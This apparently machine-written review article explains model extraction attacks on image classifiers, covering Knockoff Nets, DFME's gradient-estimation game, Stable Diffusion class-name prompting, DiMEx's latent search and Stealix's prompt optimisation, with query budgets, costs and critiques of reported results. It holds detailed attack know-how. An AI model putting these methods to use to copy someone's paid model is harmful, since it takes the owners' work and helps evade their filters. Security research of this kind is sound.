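# Using open-weight generative models to copy and attack other people's AI models

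## What is model extraction, and what has held attackers back?

Model extraction is the copying of a machine-learning model by an attacker who cannot look inside it. The attacker sends the model inputs, collects its answers and trains a second model to reproduce them. Many papers call this model stealing, and other terms vary too. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers, lists eleven alternative names for the copy alone. The *victim model* is the model under attack, and the *surrogate model* is the attacker's copy.

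People who try to copy image classifiers have mostly struggled to find suitable images to send to them. In recent years, open-weight generative models have become a new source of these images. They are image generators and related systems whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whatever the licence says. Language models can serve a similar purpose. Training one model on another's outputs is usually called distillation, whether or not the other model's owner agrees to it.

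### A paid classifier and its copy

Suppose a company collects tens of thousands of satellite photographs, pays experts to label each one as forest, river, highway, pasture and so on, and trains a classifier on them. The company keeps the classifier on its own servers and charges a small fee per query for access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send a photograph and receive an answer. A competitor opens an account, sends a few thousand photographs, and trains its own classifier on those photographs and the answers. If this works, the competitor has a land-use classifier without having paid for expert labels, and doesn't need to buy any more queries.

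In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed that such attacks worked on the commercial services of Amazon and BigML. As stand-ins for other people's models, they attacked models they had trained in their own accounts. These were logistic regressions and decision trees, which are simple by today's standards, and between 650 and 4,013 queries were enough to make a copy that matched the original on every input tested. The most obvious motive for copying a model is to avoid paying query fees. An attacker might also want a private copy of a spam or malware filter to practise getting past it, and a copy can leak information about the original's training data.

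Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stealix*, write the attacker's aim for an image classifier as follows:

minimise over θ: E [ CE( V(x), A(x; θ) ) ], with x drawn from P

V(x) is the victim's answer to image x, A(x; θ) is the surrogate's answer, θ stands for the surrogate's parameters, and P is the victim's data distribution, meaning the kind of images the victim is meant to classify. CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty for poor predictions. If the victim answers "river", the cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the surrogate gives to "river", which is about 0.1 if that probability is 90% and 2.3 if it is 10%. E takes the average over images. So the attacker wants a surrogate that, on average, gives high probability to the victim's answers on images like the company's own. The difficulty is that the attacker cannot draw x from P, although one query is enough to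 work out everything inside the brackets for any image at hand.

The finished copy can be scored on accuracy or agreement. *Accuracy* is the share of test images on which the surrogate gives the true label. *Agreement*, which much of the literature calls fidelity, is the share on which the surrogate and the victim give the same answer, right or wrong. Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate may disagree on as many as 20% of images if they err on different ones. Tramèr and colleagues note that a copy can even predict the true labels better than the original while matching it badly. Accuracy matters to a competitor who wants a working product, while someone rehearsing an attack on a malware filter needs agreement because they hope to exploit the filter's particular mistakes. Most results for image classifiers are reported as accuracy, usually beside the victim's own.

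### Access, labels and budgets

The competitor in the example has *black-box access*, meaning it can send inputs to the model and see the answers, but cannot see the weights or training data. Papers differ on how much else the attacker knows. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) assumes an attacker who does not know the victim's architecture, its training data, or even what the classes mean, so each class is only a number to the attacker.

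How much an attacker learns from each query depends on the form of the answer. A *hard label* gives only the top class ("river"). A *soft label* gives a probability for every class, perhaps 70% river, 20% highway and small amounts for the rest, which indicates how close the image is to the boundary between classes. For example, a logistic regression model multiplies each of d input numbers by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the total into a probability. An attacker who sees the exact probability can recover the total, which gives one linear equation in the d weights and the constant. With d + 1 random queries, the attacker has enough equations to solve for the model exactly. With only hard labels, Tramèr and colleagues could still match their targets on more than 99% of the input space, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

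Queries cost money, and too many may attract attention, so papers set a *query budget*, the number of inputs the attacker may send. Some state it as a total and others per class, which can mislead because 500 queries per class on a ten-class problem is 5,000 queries. In 2016 Google's minimum price for access to a customer's model was $0.50 per 1,000 queries. At that rate, 5,000 queries would cost $2.50 and 20 million would cost $10,000.

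Recent attacks use two kinds of open-weight model. The first, a *diffusion model*, generates images. Its developers add random noise to ordinary pictures and train a network to remove it. To make a new picture, a user starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise at each step until an image remains. A text prompt, such as "a river seen from above", steers the steps toward a matching image. Many diffusion models, including the widely used Stable Diffusion, save a lot of computation by working in a *latent space*, a compressed numerical description of the image, and decoding to pixels only at the end. Zhuang and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion with 25 steps per image. The same prompt with fresh noise gives a new image, so an attacker can use one good prompt to generate as many queries as the budget allows.

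A *vision-language model* relates images to text. The most important type here is CLIP, which has one part that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that turns text into a list of the same length. Its developers trained the two parts together on captioned pictures, so that the lists for a picture and its own caption point in nearly the same direction and those for mismatched pairs do not. The cosine of the angle between an image's list and a text's list then measures how well the text fits the image. CLIP-type models do not write text, but other vision-language models can describe a picture or suggest a prompt for making more like it.

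### The missing images

The company in the example has tens of thousands of labelled satellite photographs, but the competitor may have only a handful. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) measured how accurate a copy can be when the attacker queries the victim with images from a different dataset. The victim was a classifier with 95.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs in ten everyday classes. Querying it with images from CIFAR-100, which comes from the same larger collection of photographs, produced a copy with 93.5% accuracy. The best copy reached 66.6% with photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) and 37.2% with handwritten digits.

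However, the same researchers copied a house-number classifier to over 84% accuracy by sending it random noise. They suppose this worked because reading digits is an easier task for a neural network, and conclude that resemblance to the victim's data becomes critical when the task is complex. This limits attackers, because classifiers for easy tasks are seldom worth stealing. The researchers also speculate, without estimating the costs, that collecting a good enough stand-in dataset might cost nearly as much as training a model from scratch.

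Zhuang and colleagues measured the gap more cleanly by attacking a satellite-image classifier that was 98.2% accurate. The attacks used 500 queries per class and received only hard labels. Querying with the victim's own training images produced a copy with 95.6% accuracy, while querying with CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles produced one with 40.1%.

Some experiments assume that the attacker doesn't have this problem. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026), for example, the attacker's queries come from a 20% slice of the same dataset that supplied the victim's training images. That is reasonable for studying other questions, but such data is what a real attacker is most likely to lack. *D-ADD* (2025) describes an older family of attacks that start with only a few images from the victim's training set and make more by adding small perturbations. The resulting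 copies are much less accurate than those from other attacks, partly because these attacks were meant to trace the victim's decision boundaries rather than to replace the victim.

### Public images

*Knockoff Nets* took the most direct way around the problem by sending the victim whatever images are freely available. The attacker sends a large number of images, records the probabilities the victim returns, and trains a surrogate (the "knockoff") on the image-probability pairs. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), a re-examination of the attack, describes an attacker who samples queries from ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, receives the full list of probabilities for each image from the API, and starts the surrogate from a publicly available network already trained on images.

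Orekondy and colleagues found that an attacker could make a copy that performed well by sending the victim model random images from a different distribution than its training data. This worked even when the copy had a different architecture from the victim. In some settings, they needed fewer queries if a learning algorithm used the earlier answers to choose which images to send next. They also made what they considered a reasonable copy of an image-analysis API for as little as $30.

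This seems to contradict the results with house numbers and handwritten digits, but I think the different pools of images explain most of the disagreement. ImageNet is so broad that a sample from it will contain something a bit like almost any everyday photograph, whereas a set of handwritten digits contains only digits. Pre-training the surrogate matters too. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) reports a re-test by Atli and colleagues in which the attack worked well across different architectures, provided that both victim and surrogate started from pre-trained networks.

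The figure of 40.1% on satellite images comes from a test of Knockoff Nets by a team that includes one of its inventors. The test was harsh because the queries came from CIFAR-10 alone and the victim returned hard labels. When the team instead queried a CIFAR-10 classifier with satellite images, the copy reached 24.4% accuracy. An attacker with the victim's own data and the same budget per class reached 76.7%. A broader pool of images would presumably have done better in both cases. But for a specialised victim, such as a classifier of medical scans or of faults on a production line, it is unclear whether any public pool would contain enough relevant images.

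### A generator trained against the victim

The other answer was to do without real images altogether, which is known as *data-free extraction*. Truong and colleagues called their version DFME. The attacker builds a small image generator with random starting parameters and trains it, alongside the surrogate, on nothing except the victim's answers. The generator turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). Victim and surrogate both classify that image, and the attacker measures how far apart their answers are. Writing V for the victim, S for the surrogate and L for the disagreement, the procedure is a game:

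minimise over S, maximise over G: E [ L( V(G(z)), S(G(z)) ) ]

Training adjusts the surrogate to match the victim's answers, and adjusts the generator to produce images on which the two models still differ. As the surrogate improves, the generator has to produce new kinds of images to expose the remaining differences. The images don't have to look like anything recognizable as long as they do this.

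The choice of L mattered. Distillation usually compares the two models' probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but this gives a weaker training signal as the surrogate approaches the victim. The researchers instead added up the absolute differences between the models' *logits*, the raw scores that a classifier computes for each class before converting them to probabilities. An API does not return logits, but the logarithm of each probability equals its logit minus a constant that is the same for every class. The logits of the victims they examined averaged almost exactly zero, so subtracting the mean from the log-probabilities recovers the logits. The CIFAR-10 copy reached 76.7% accuracy with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and 88.1% with the logit difference.

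A harder problem is how to train the generator at all. Normally one would compute the gradient of L, the direction in which to change each pixel so as to increase the disagreement, by working backwards through both models. The attacker cannot work backwards through a model on somebody else's server, and has to estimate the gradient by experiment:

g = d × [ L(x + εu) − L(x) ] / ε × u

Here x is the image, d is the number of values in it, u is a random direction and ε is a very small step, 0.001 in these experiments. The attacker sends the image, sends it again with a barely visible change, and sees whether the disagreement rises or falls. The generator should then move in whichever direction, u or its opposite, increases the disagreement. (Strictly, the attacker applies the change just before the generator's last operation, which squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1.) The attacker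 can then pass the estimate back through the generator in the ordinary way, because the generator is the attacker's own.

With only one random direction, this is a very poor estimate of the gradient, almost at right angles to the true one, but it was good enough for the attack. Using ten directions per estimate roughly doubled the queries needed to reach 85% accuracy, from 10 million to 20 million, because the extra precision did not make up for the extra queries each estimate required. The attack did need the estimate to have the correct sign. When the researchers flipped its direction at random half of the time, the copy's accuracy never got beyond 20%.

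DFME reached 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 million queries, and 95.2% on house numbers with 2 million, where random noise had already given 84%. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) notes that attacks of this type need millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets needs thousands. According to the DFME paper, DFME's query counts also leave out the queries spent finding good settings, and early experiments suggested that the attack may be sensitive to those settings.

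### What happened when the API became realistic

Zhuang and colleagues later reran DFME at 2 million queries per class, first under the original conditions. They then added two restrictions that a real service might impose, one at a time, so the last row of the table includes both.

| Accuracy of the copy | CIFAR-10 | DomainNet | EuroSAT | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim, for reference | 93.8% | 83.9% | 98.2% | 82.7% |
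| Soft labels, unrounded images | 87.4% | 83.0% | 19.0% | 6.6% |
| Soft labels, rounded images | 76.4% | 72.0% | 10.2% | 6.6% |
| Hard labels, rounded images | 23.7% | 18.5% | 11.1% | 6.6% |

The first result on CIFAR-10, 87.4%, is close to what the inventors reported, so the re-test seems to have reproduced the attack faithfully.

The fall to 76.4% comes from file formats. DFME produces pixel values anywhere between −1 and 1, while an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. Neighbouring whole numbers are about 0.008 apart on DFME's scale, but the test change to each pixel is roughly 0.001 or less. Rounding therefore makes most pixels in the two images identical and removes much of the difference the attacker wanted to measure. Some pixels will be close enough to a rounding boundary to change by a whole unit, and the surrogate can still learn from the soft labels, which may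 be why the attack lost eleven points rather than collapsing.

With hard labels the attack did collapse, to 23.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes. A tiny change to an image rarely changes the top class, so the victim usually gives the same answer for both versions. Any remaining difference in L then comes from the surrogate, which the attacker already knows fully. The generator therefore gets no guidance from the victim, not even the sign, which the earlier experiment had shown to be indispensable. The surrogate also has less to learn from, because logits can't be recovered from a label without probabilities. The re-test does not separate these two effects.

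The other columns are in some ways worse for DFME. It got only 19.0% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images much like those in the example above, even under the most favorable conditions. It failed throughout on PASCAL VOC, which contains everyday photographs at 256 by 256 pixels. The researchers attribute this to the higher resolution, although they also had to train with smaller batches on that dataset because they lacked computing power. The original DFME experiments used only CIFAR-10 and house numbers, so DFME's claims did not cover these datasets.

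The 23.7% figure is not necessarily the ceiling for attacks that train a generator from scratch. Zhuang and colleagues were proposing a rival method, and their comparison leaves out a 2022 attack by Sanyal and colleagues, which they cite, that was designed specifically for hard labels. The re-test does show that DFME depended on an unusually permissive API, one that accepted images no camera could produce and returned full probabilities. Much of that dependence arises because the generator has to learn everything from the victim's outputs. An attacker who downloads a generator that already makes realistic images can use those queries to train the surrogate instead.

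## How does an open image generator replace the missing data?

An attacker who downloads Stable Diffusion can generate images of dogs, trucks and river deltas without using any queries to the victim model to train the generator. Researchers have used such generators for model extraction in two ways. Most put the names of the victim's classes into prompts and send the resulting images to the victim. A newer method works without the names, searching the generator's latent space for images that the victim classifies with low confidence.

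### Prompting with class names

In the basic version of the attack, the attacker generates images for every class with a prompt such as "a photo of a dog", sends each image to the victim once, and trains the surrogate on the images and the victim's answers. Generating an image takes computing time but no queries.

Before anyone presented it as an attack, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) used a similar method in *Is Synthetic Data From Diffusion Models Ready for Knowledge Distillation?* to compress large classifiers into small ones without the original training images. They generated images of the thousand classes in ImageNet, ran the large classifier on them, and trained the small one, called the student, to match its probabilities. In one test the original classifier recognised 102 types of flower with 87.9% accuracy, and the student reached 85.4%, although none of the generated classes was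 one of those flower types. So the images don't have to show the victim's classes, at least when the victim returns a probability for every class. The paper points out that the method also works on a black-box model. But the researchers weren't trying to steal anything, so they had no reason to limit how many times they queried the classifier. Their ImageNet experiments used between 140,000 and 1.28 million images, and a small student's accuracy rose from 60.1% to 68.3% over that range.

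They also found that the most realistic images were not the best ones to learn from. At each step, the diffusion models they used predict the noise in the image twice, once with the prompt and once without, and combine the two predictions:

noise = n(no prompt) + s × [ n(prompt) − n(no prompt) ]

A larger s pushes the image harder toward the prompt. Relatively small values of s produced better students, even though images made with s = 2 included a dog with two heads and those made with s = 4 looked much better. A plausible reason is that a strong push toward the prompt makes the images more alike. If so, an attacker who keeps the generator's default settings, which are meant to produce attractive pictures, probably gets a somewhat worse copy than a smaller s would give.

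Researchers moved from compression to attack within months. In *Latent Code Augmentation Based on Stable Diffusion for Data-free Substitute Attacks* (2023), first circulated as *Data-free Black-box Attack based on Diffusion Model*, Shao, Meng and colleagues found that class names alone made poor prompts. They produced drawings, landscapes, close-ups and even pictures of text. For some CIFAR-100 classes, the victim model assigned fewer than 10% of the images to the intended class. Ambiguous class names, such as "ray" and "mouse", may be part of the reason.

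Their remedy is to filter the images before training the surrogate. The attacker sends each generated image twice, once unchanged and once with a little random noise, and keeps it if the answer hardly changes or, with hard labels, if the label stays the same. This test can find images that lie well inside a class. Shao and colleagues describe them as images that probably belong to the victim's training data, but the victim cannot have trained on newly generated images. The attacker collects about ten of the kept images per class and converts them into latent codes. Stable Diffusion then makes new images from rotated, cropped, blurred or blended versions of the codes, together with the class-name prompt.

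On CIFAR-10, collecting the ten images per class took 389 queries with soft labels and 269 with hard labels. The rest of the attack took far more queries because the victim labelled every image that the surrogate trained on. The total query budget was 500,000 for CIFAR-10 and 3 million for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

It is also hard to tell how good the copies were. Shao and colleagues wanted surrogates for crafting adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong, so they report how often these images fooled the victim, not the surrogate's accuracy or agreement with the victim. On CIFAR-100, that success rate was 60.9% with plain class-name prompts and 97.6% with the full method. A high success rate does not guarantee a faithful copy. *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025)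 tracked a surrogate through its early training on generated images. Its success rate rose for about five passes over the data and then fell, while its accuracy kept rising.

### Training on images the victim never saw

An attacker who can afford only 100 queries can still generate 50,000 images. Hondru and Ionescu (2023), in *Towards Few-Call Model Stealing via Active Self-Paced Knowledge Distillation*, found a use for the images left over. For CIFAR-10 they generated 5,000 images per class, using the prompts "an image of a" and "a photo of a" followed by the class name. Their attack then works as follows:

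1. The current surrogate sorts the images into classes. The attacker picks some from each class to send to the victim, favouring those near the centre of the class because the victim is more likely to mislabel outliers.
2. The surrogate trains on the images that the victim has labelled.
3. Every remaining image gets a guessed label from the five labelled images closest to it, as measured by the surrogate's internal representation of each image.
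4. The surrogate trains on all the images, and the cycle starts again until the queries run out. Most experiments used three cycles.

With soft labels, the guess in step 3 is a weighted sum:

label(x) = Σ (1 − d_j) × y_j, for j = 1 to 5

Here y_j is the victim's answer for the j-th neighbour and d_j is that neighbour's distance from x, so closer neighbours count for more. With hard labels, the five neighbours vote. The attacker knows which class each image was prompted to show, and drops the image if the guessed label differs. This removed about 2% of the images.

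Hondru and Ionescu scored each copy by how often it agreed with the victim on test images. In one set of tests, the victim was AlexNet, an old and fairly small image classifier, and the surrogate was a version of it half as wide. With four queries per class, the surrogate agreed with the victim on 40.9% of images, compared with 27.7% for ordinary training on the same number of labelled images. By 256 queries per class, the difference was within the variation between runs. At 4,096 per class, or about 41,000 queries in all, the scores were 67.8% and 66.3%. The selection and guessing therefore help a lot when queries are very scarce, but add little for an attacker who can make a few hundred per class.

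The comparison with Knockoff Nets is more informative about the generator itself. On CIFAR-10, Knockoff Nets queried the victim with photographs from CIFAR-100, which is about as close a substitute as an attacker could find. It beat the attack with Stable Diffusion images at budgets between 32 and 1,024 queries per class, and lost to it at the smallest and largest budgets. For the other two victims, which classified dishes and facial expressions, Knockoff Nets had to use general ImageNet photographs, and the generated images gave clearly better copies. This is roughly what one would expect if a generator mainly saves the attacker from having to find a good public dataset, and real photographs are still competitive when a very good one exists.

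Shi and colleagues dropped the guessing step and used the prompts as labels. For each victim, they generated 200,000 images with the prompt "a photo of a" and the class name, running Stable Diffusion for 50 steps per image, and shrank them to the victim's input size. They first trained the surrogate on these images without querying the victim, labeling an image generated from the word "dog" as a dog. Then they picked an equal number of images from each class, sent each one to the victim once, and continued training on the hard labels it returned. With 5,000 queries, this second stage took ten minutes on a single GPU.

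Shi and colleagues criticise the earlier attack by Shao and colleagues for using too many queries, and blame the noise test. The published counts do not support this, since the test took a few hundred of the 500,000 queries. The newer attack uses fewer queries because it does not use the victim model to label every training image.

### Results with few queries

The table shows the accuracy of the copies Shi and colleagues made with hard labels. The victim was always a ResNet-34 and the surrogate a ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same type. The five rival attacks, like DFME, train or optimise their own source of images using the victim's outputs. Most use a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), a generator trained in competition with another network.

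| Victim's dataset | Queries | Victim | Best rival | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.9% | 12.6% | 81.5% |
| ImageNette | 1,000 | 92.3% | 11.3% | 70.0% |
| ImageSquawk | 30 | 92.5% | 11.5% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 150,000 | 79.9% | 1.3% | 60.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200,000 | 64.6% | 0.7% | 46.0% |

ImageNette and ImageSquawk are small subsets of ImageNet. The paper's text also gives 81.6%, 81.8% and, in one place, 87% for the CIFAR-10 result. The 87% looks like a mistake, because the paper reports 84.2% for 10,000 queries and 87.9% for 200,000.

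With 5,000 queries on CIFAR-10, all five rivals scored between 10.5% and 12.6%, where guessing would give 10%. The generators of DFME and a later rival were still producing images that looked like noise. These results are weak evidence of how well the rivals work with the query budgets they were designed for. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal et al., 2022), which describes one of the five attacks, used 8 million queries and presented this as a large reduction on earlier work. Shi and colleagues also gave the rivals up to 500,000 queries on CIFAR-10, and their own attack, still using 5,000, stayed at least 20 percentage points ahead. Even 500,000 is a small fraction of 8 million, but this range matters to an attacker who pays for queries.

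The comparison lacks a competing method that starts with realistic images. Shi and colleagues tested Knockoff Nets only as a way of producing adversarial examples, and did not compare their copies with those of Hondru and Ionescu. The results therefore establish that a ready-made generator beats one trained from scratch on a small budget, but not that it beats a set of suitable photographs.

The query budgets in the lower rows are not very small either. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so 150,000 queries is three per image. For Tiny-ImageNet, the number of queries equals the number of generated images, which suggests that the attacker sent all of them. Only attacks on ten-class victims succeeded with a few thousand queries or fewer.

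The ImageSquawk result reached 73.6% accuracy with 30 queries, or three per class. It would be surprising if so few labels accounted for that accuracy, so most of it must come from the training before the first query. When Shi and colleagues skipped that stage on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 47.9%. When they kept it but made no queries, the surrogate still scored 80.6%. Soft labels made the queries more useful, raising the surrogate's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 88.8% with the same 5,000 queries.

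### Searching the latent space

Class-name prompts produce typical examples of each class. Another approach is to look for images on which the victim's answer is least certain, since these lie near the boundaries that the surrogate has to reproduce. In *DiMEx*, Thesia and Suthar (2026) proposed searching the latent space of Stable Diffusion for such images. They argue that a GAN-based attack starts by generating noise and wastes thousands of queries before it generates anything useful, which they call the cold-start problem. A pretrained generator with fixed parameters can produce a recognisable image for even the first query.

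In the version of Stable Diffusion they used, a latent code z is a grid of 4 × 64 × 64 values, or 16,384 numbers. The attacker wants the code whose image G(z) makes the victim most unsure. Thesia and Suthar measure this with the Shannon entropy of the victim's probabilities:

maximise over z: − Σ p_i log p_i, where p = V(G(z))

Here p_i is the probability that the victim V gives to class i. The entropy is 0 if V gives one class a probability of 1, about 0.69 if V splits the probability evenly between two classes, and about 2.30 if V gives ten classes 10% each.

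Searching 16,384 dimensions by trial and error would take far too many queries. DiMEx therefore draws a random matrix A once at the start and tries only codes of the form z = Aθ, where θ is a much shorter list of numbers. This restricts the search to a random slice of the latent space. The method relies on that slice containing enough uncertain images, which is plausible if there are many such images and they are widely spread.

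The search within the slice uses *Bayesian optimisation*, a technique for finding the maximum of a function when each evaluation takes substantial time or resources. After each round, the attacker fits a statistical model (a Gaussian process) to the entropies observed so far. For any untried θ, the model predicts the entropy and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The attacker then chooses the next θ using a scoring rule that gives weight to both high predicted entropy and high uncertainty. This lets the attacker learn from the victim's answers without estimating gradients, which DFME had to do.

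Once the search has picked a code z, the attacker adds small random changes to it to make a cloud of K nearby codes:

z_k = z + ε_k, for k = 1 to K

The victim labels the images made from all of these, and the surrogate eventually trains on the whole collection. One uncertain image shows only that a boundary is close, but the surrogate can learn which way the boundary runs from a cloud of images on both sides of it. These clouds use up the query budget quickly. With clouds of 20, for example, 2,000 queries would cover only 100 places in the latent space.

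Thesia and Suthar report agreement on five datasets. These are their hard-label figures for DFME and DiMEx at the smallest and largest budgets:

| Victim's dataset | DFME, 2,000 queries | DiMEx, 2,000 queries | DFME, 100,000 queries | DiMEx, 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 35.6% | 52.1% | 94.1% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25.1% | 41.5% | 85.2% | 83.1% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 38.2% | 55.4% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
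| STL-10 | 12.4% | 45.2% | 79.4% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% | 59.4% |

At 2,000 queries, DiMEx leads on every dataset. By 100,000, DFME has overtaken it on house numbers, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, but not on STL-10, which has larger images, or CIFAR-100, which has many more classes. Some reversal is to be expected, because DFME's generator keeps training and can adapt to the victim, while DiMEx stays within one random slice of a fixed generator. DiMEx's early lead is also of limited use, since its copy still disagrees with the victim on almost half of all house numbers.

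### Problems with the DiMEx results

Two teams, Shao and colleagues and Hondru and Ionescu, attacked classifiers in 2023 using Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model. Thesia and Suthar are therefore wrong to call DiMEx, which came more than two years later, the first extraction framework to exploit such models. Each of the earlier teams also claimed to be first in some way, though Shao and colleagues limited their claim to data-free substitute attacks. Shao and colleagues also altered latent codes to get better queries. Compared with these attacks, DiMEx appears to be new in using Bayesian optimisation to choose the codes.

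A more serious problem is that the DFME results in the table are implausibly good. On CIFAR-10, Thesia and Suthar report 85.2% agreement for DFME with hard labels and only 100,000 queries. The original DFME experiments used 20 million queries and soft labels to reach a similar accuracy, and the attack collapsed with hard labels when Zhuang and colleagues re-tested it. The experiments by Shi and colleagues are a closer comparison because they also used hard labels, a ResNet-34 victim and a ResNet-18 surrogate. On CIFAR-100, their DFME copy was 1.05% accurate after 150,000 queries, which is no better than guessing, while Thesia and Suthar report 40.0% after 100,000. Thesia and Suthar's figure measures agreement rather than accuracy, but this can't account for such a large gap.

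DFME should also fail here, because its generator needs gradients from the victim, as *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* (2024) notes, and hard labels give almost no information for estimating them. Perhaps Thesia and Suthar modified DFME or started its surrogate from a network already trained on photographs, as they did with the victims, but their paper describes no such change. If the only error is that the DFME baseline is too strong, correcting it would make DiMEx look better at every budget and might remove the reversal at 100,000 queries. But the same experimental set-up produced the DiMEx figures, so an unexplained error in one column is a reason to doubt the others.

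A further difficulty with the hard-label results is that DiMEx's search maximises the entropy of the victim's probabilities, which a hard label doesn't provide. Treating the label as a probability of 1 for the top class and 0 for the rest would give every image an entropy of 0, so the Gaussian process could not guide the search towards one part of the latent space over another. Thesia and Suthar nevertheless say that their experiments assume an API that returns only the top class, and they report separate hard-label and soft-label columns.

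The attacker could get around this by counting how many different labels come back from one cloud of similar images and taking a mixture as a sign that a boundary is near, or by using the surrogate's uncertainty in place of the victim's. The published algorithm does neither, and computes the entropy directly from the victim's output. The search may have used probabilities in both columns, with only the surrogate's training restricted to hard labels. If so, the 52.1% on house numbers is not really a hard-label result. The soft-label result on the same test, 65.4% against 42.8% for DFME, is at least consistent with the method as described.

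Even with soft labels, it is unclear whether the search helps. High entropy in a digit classifier's output could mean that the image looks halfway between a 3 and an 8, or that it shows something other than a digit, such as a sofa. The paper mentions no text prompt that would restrict Stable Diffusion to pictures of digits. It also does not compare the search with randomly chosen latent codes or with class-name prompts, so the early lead might come entirely from starting with a trained generator. Hondru and Ionescu took nearly the opposite approach, preferring images near the centre of a class, and found that this helped when they could make only a few queries.

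For now, the case for open generators as a source of queries rests mainly on class-name prompting, which is also much easier to carry out. If the search in DiMEx worked as described, its main advantage might be that the attacker doesn't need to know what the classes are called. Prompt-based attacks do require this, and a manufacturer's classifier might return only "defect type 7", which is harder to turn into a prompt than "dog". Zhuang and colleagues also criticise earlier diffusion-based attacks for relying heavily on hand-written prompts.

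## Can an attacker succeed without knowing how to describe the data?

Someone who wants to copy a classifier that returns "defect type 7" may not know what to ask an image generator for, but might have a photograph of a faulty part. Zhuang and colleagues designed Stealix (ICML 2025) for an attacker in roughly this position. The attack starts from one photograph per class and searches for a text prompt that makes Stable Diffusion generate more images of that class. It uses the victim model's outputs to correct the prompt.

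### One photograph per class

The attacker in these experiments receives only hard labels and knows neither the victim's architecture nor its training data. For each class, the attacker has one real image (the *seed image*) and a fixed number of queries. Zhuang and colleagues also assume that the attacker has no skill in writing prompts, and they withhold the class names because a name might make a good prompt. The attacker knows that a photograph belongs to class 3, for example, only because the victim returned "3" for it.

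The attacker in Stealix is a competitor who has a little data of the right kind but can't produce more. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) classifies attacks by how the attacker's data relates to the victim's, and the most straightforward case is an attacker with data from the same or a similar distribution. The Stealix attacker has such data, though only ten images for a ten-class victim, so strictly speaking the attack is not data-free.

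### Turning images into a prompt

Stealix handles each class separately. As the attack proceeds, the attacker sorts the generated images into accepted ones, which the victim assigned to the wanted class, and rejected ones, which it assigned to another class. A *triplet* consists of the seed image, one accepted image and one rejected image. For each triplet, the attacker finds a prompt that fits the seed and accepted images but not the rejected one.

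OpenCLIP, an open-weight model of the CLIP type, measures the fit. The attacker looks for the prompt p that gives the smallest total loss over the three images, where the loss for an image x is:

loss(x, p) = 1 − cos( I(x), T(p) ), if V(x) = c

loss(x, p) = max( 0, cos( I(x), T(p) ) ), if V(x) ≠ c

Here c is the wanted class, V(x) is the victim's label for the image, and I(x) and T(p) are the lists of numbers that OpenCLIP computes for the image and the prompt. The first line pulls the prompt toward the seed and the accepted image, and the second pushes it away from the rejected one. Losses that do both are called contrastive. Because of the maximum in the second line, making the prompt the opposite of the rejected image lowers the loss no further than making it unrelated.

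The usual way to minimise a loss is to make many small adjustments, but a prompt consists of *tokens*, words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and there is nothing halfway between "river" and "road". Stealix gets around this with a method called PEZ, introduced by Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*. As *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) explains, PEZ keeps two versions of the prompt. The soft version is a series of number lists that can take any values, and the hard version replaces each list with that of the nearest real token. In simplified form, each step is:

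hard = the real tokens nearest to soft

soft ← soft − 0.1 × (gradient of the loss at hard)

Small changes build up in the soft prompt until one of its lists is closer to a different token, and then a word in the hard prompt changes. Stealix uses prompts of 16 tokens, stops after 500 steps and keeps the hard prompt. This all runs on the attacker's own computer and uses no queries, since the victim has already labelled the three images.

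The resulting prompts are mostly gibberish with a few relevant words. For the forest class of the EuroSAT satellite dataset, one prompt included "jungle", and the prompts for rivers and for seas and lakes included "port" and "bahamas". Stable Diffusion can still follow them, probably because the version used here encodes prompts with OpenCLIP's text encoder. Prompt length made little difference. On EuroSAT, the copies reached 62.5% accuracy with 4 tokens, 65.9% with 16 and 64.3% with 32.

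### Scoring prompts and recombining triplets

A prompt that OpenCLIP scores highly may still produce images that the victim puts in the wrong class. The attacker therefore generates M images from each prompt, sends them to the victim, and calculates the *prompt consistency*:

PC = (number of the M images that the victim assigns to class c) / M

M is 10 in the experiments, so testing a prompt takes ten queries. These queries also supply training data, because the surrogate later trains on every generated image, accepted or rejected, with the victim's label. But ten images give only a rough score. A prompt that succeeds 70% of the time could easily score from 4 to 9 out of 10.

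The attack uses these scores in a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly recombines the better ones. The candidates are triplets:

1. The attacker starts with ten candidates that contain only the seed image, since there are no generated images yet. Each one yields a prompt, from a different random starting point, and each prompt yields ten labelled images.
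2. The candidate with the highest prompt consistency goes into the next generation unchanged.
3. The attacker selects five parents. To pick each parent, the attacker draws five candidates at random and takes the one with the best score.
4. To make a new triplet, the attacker combines images from two parents, perhaps the accepted image from one and the rejected image from the other. This is the crossover step.
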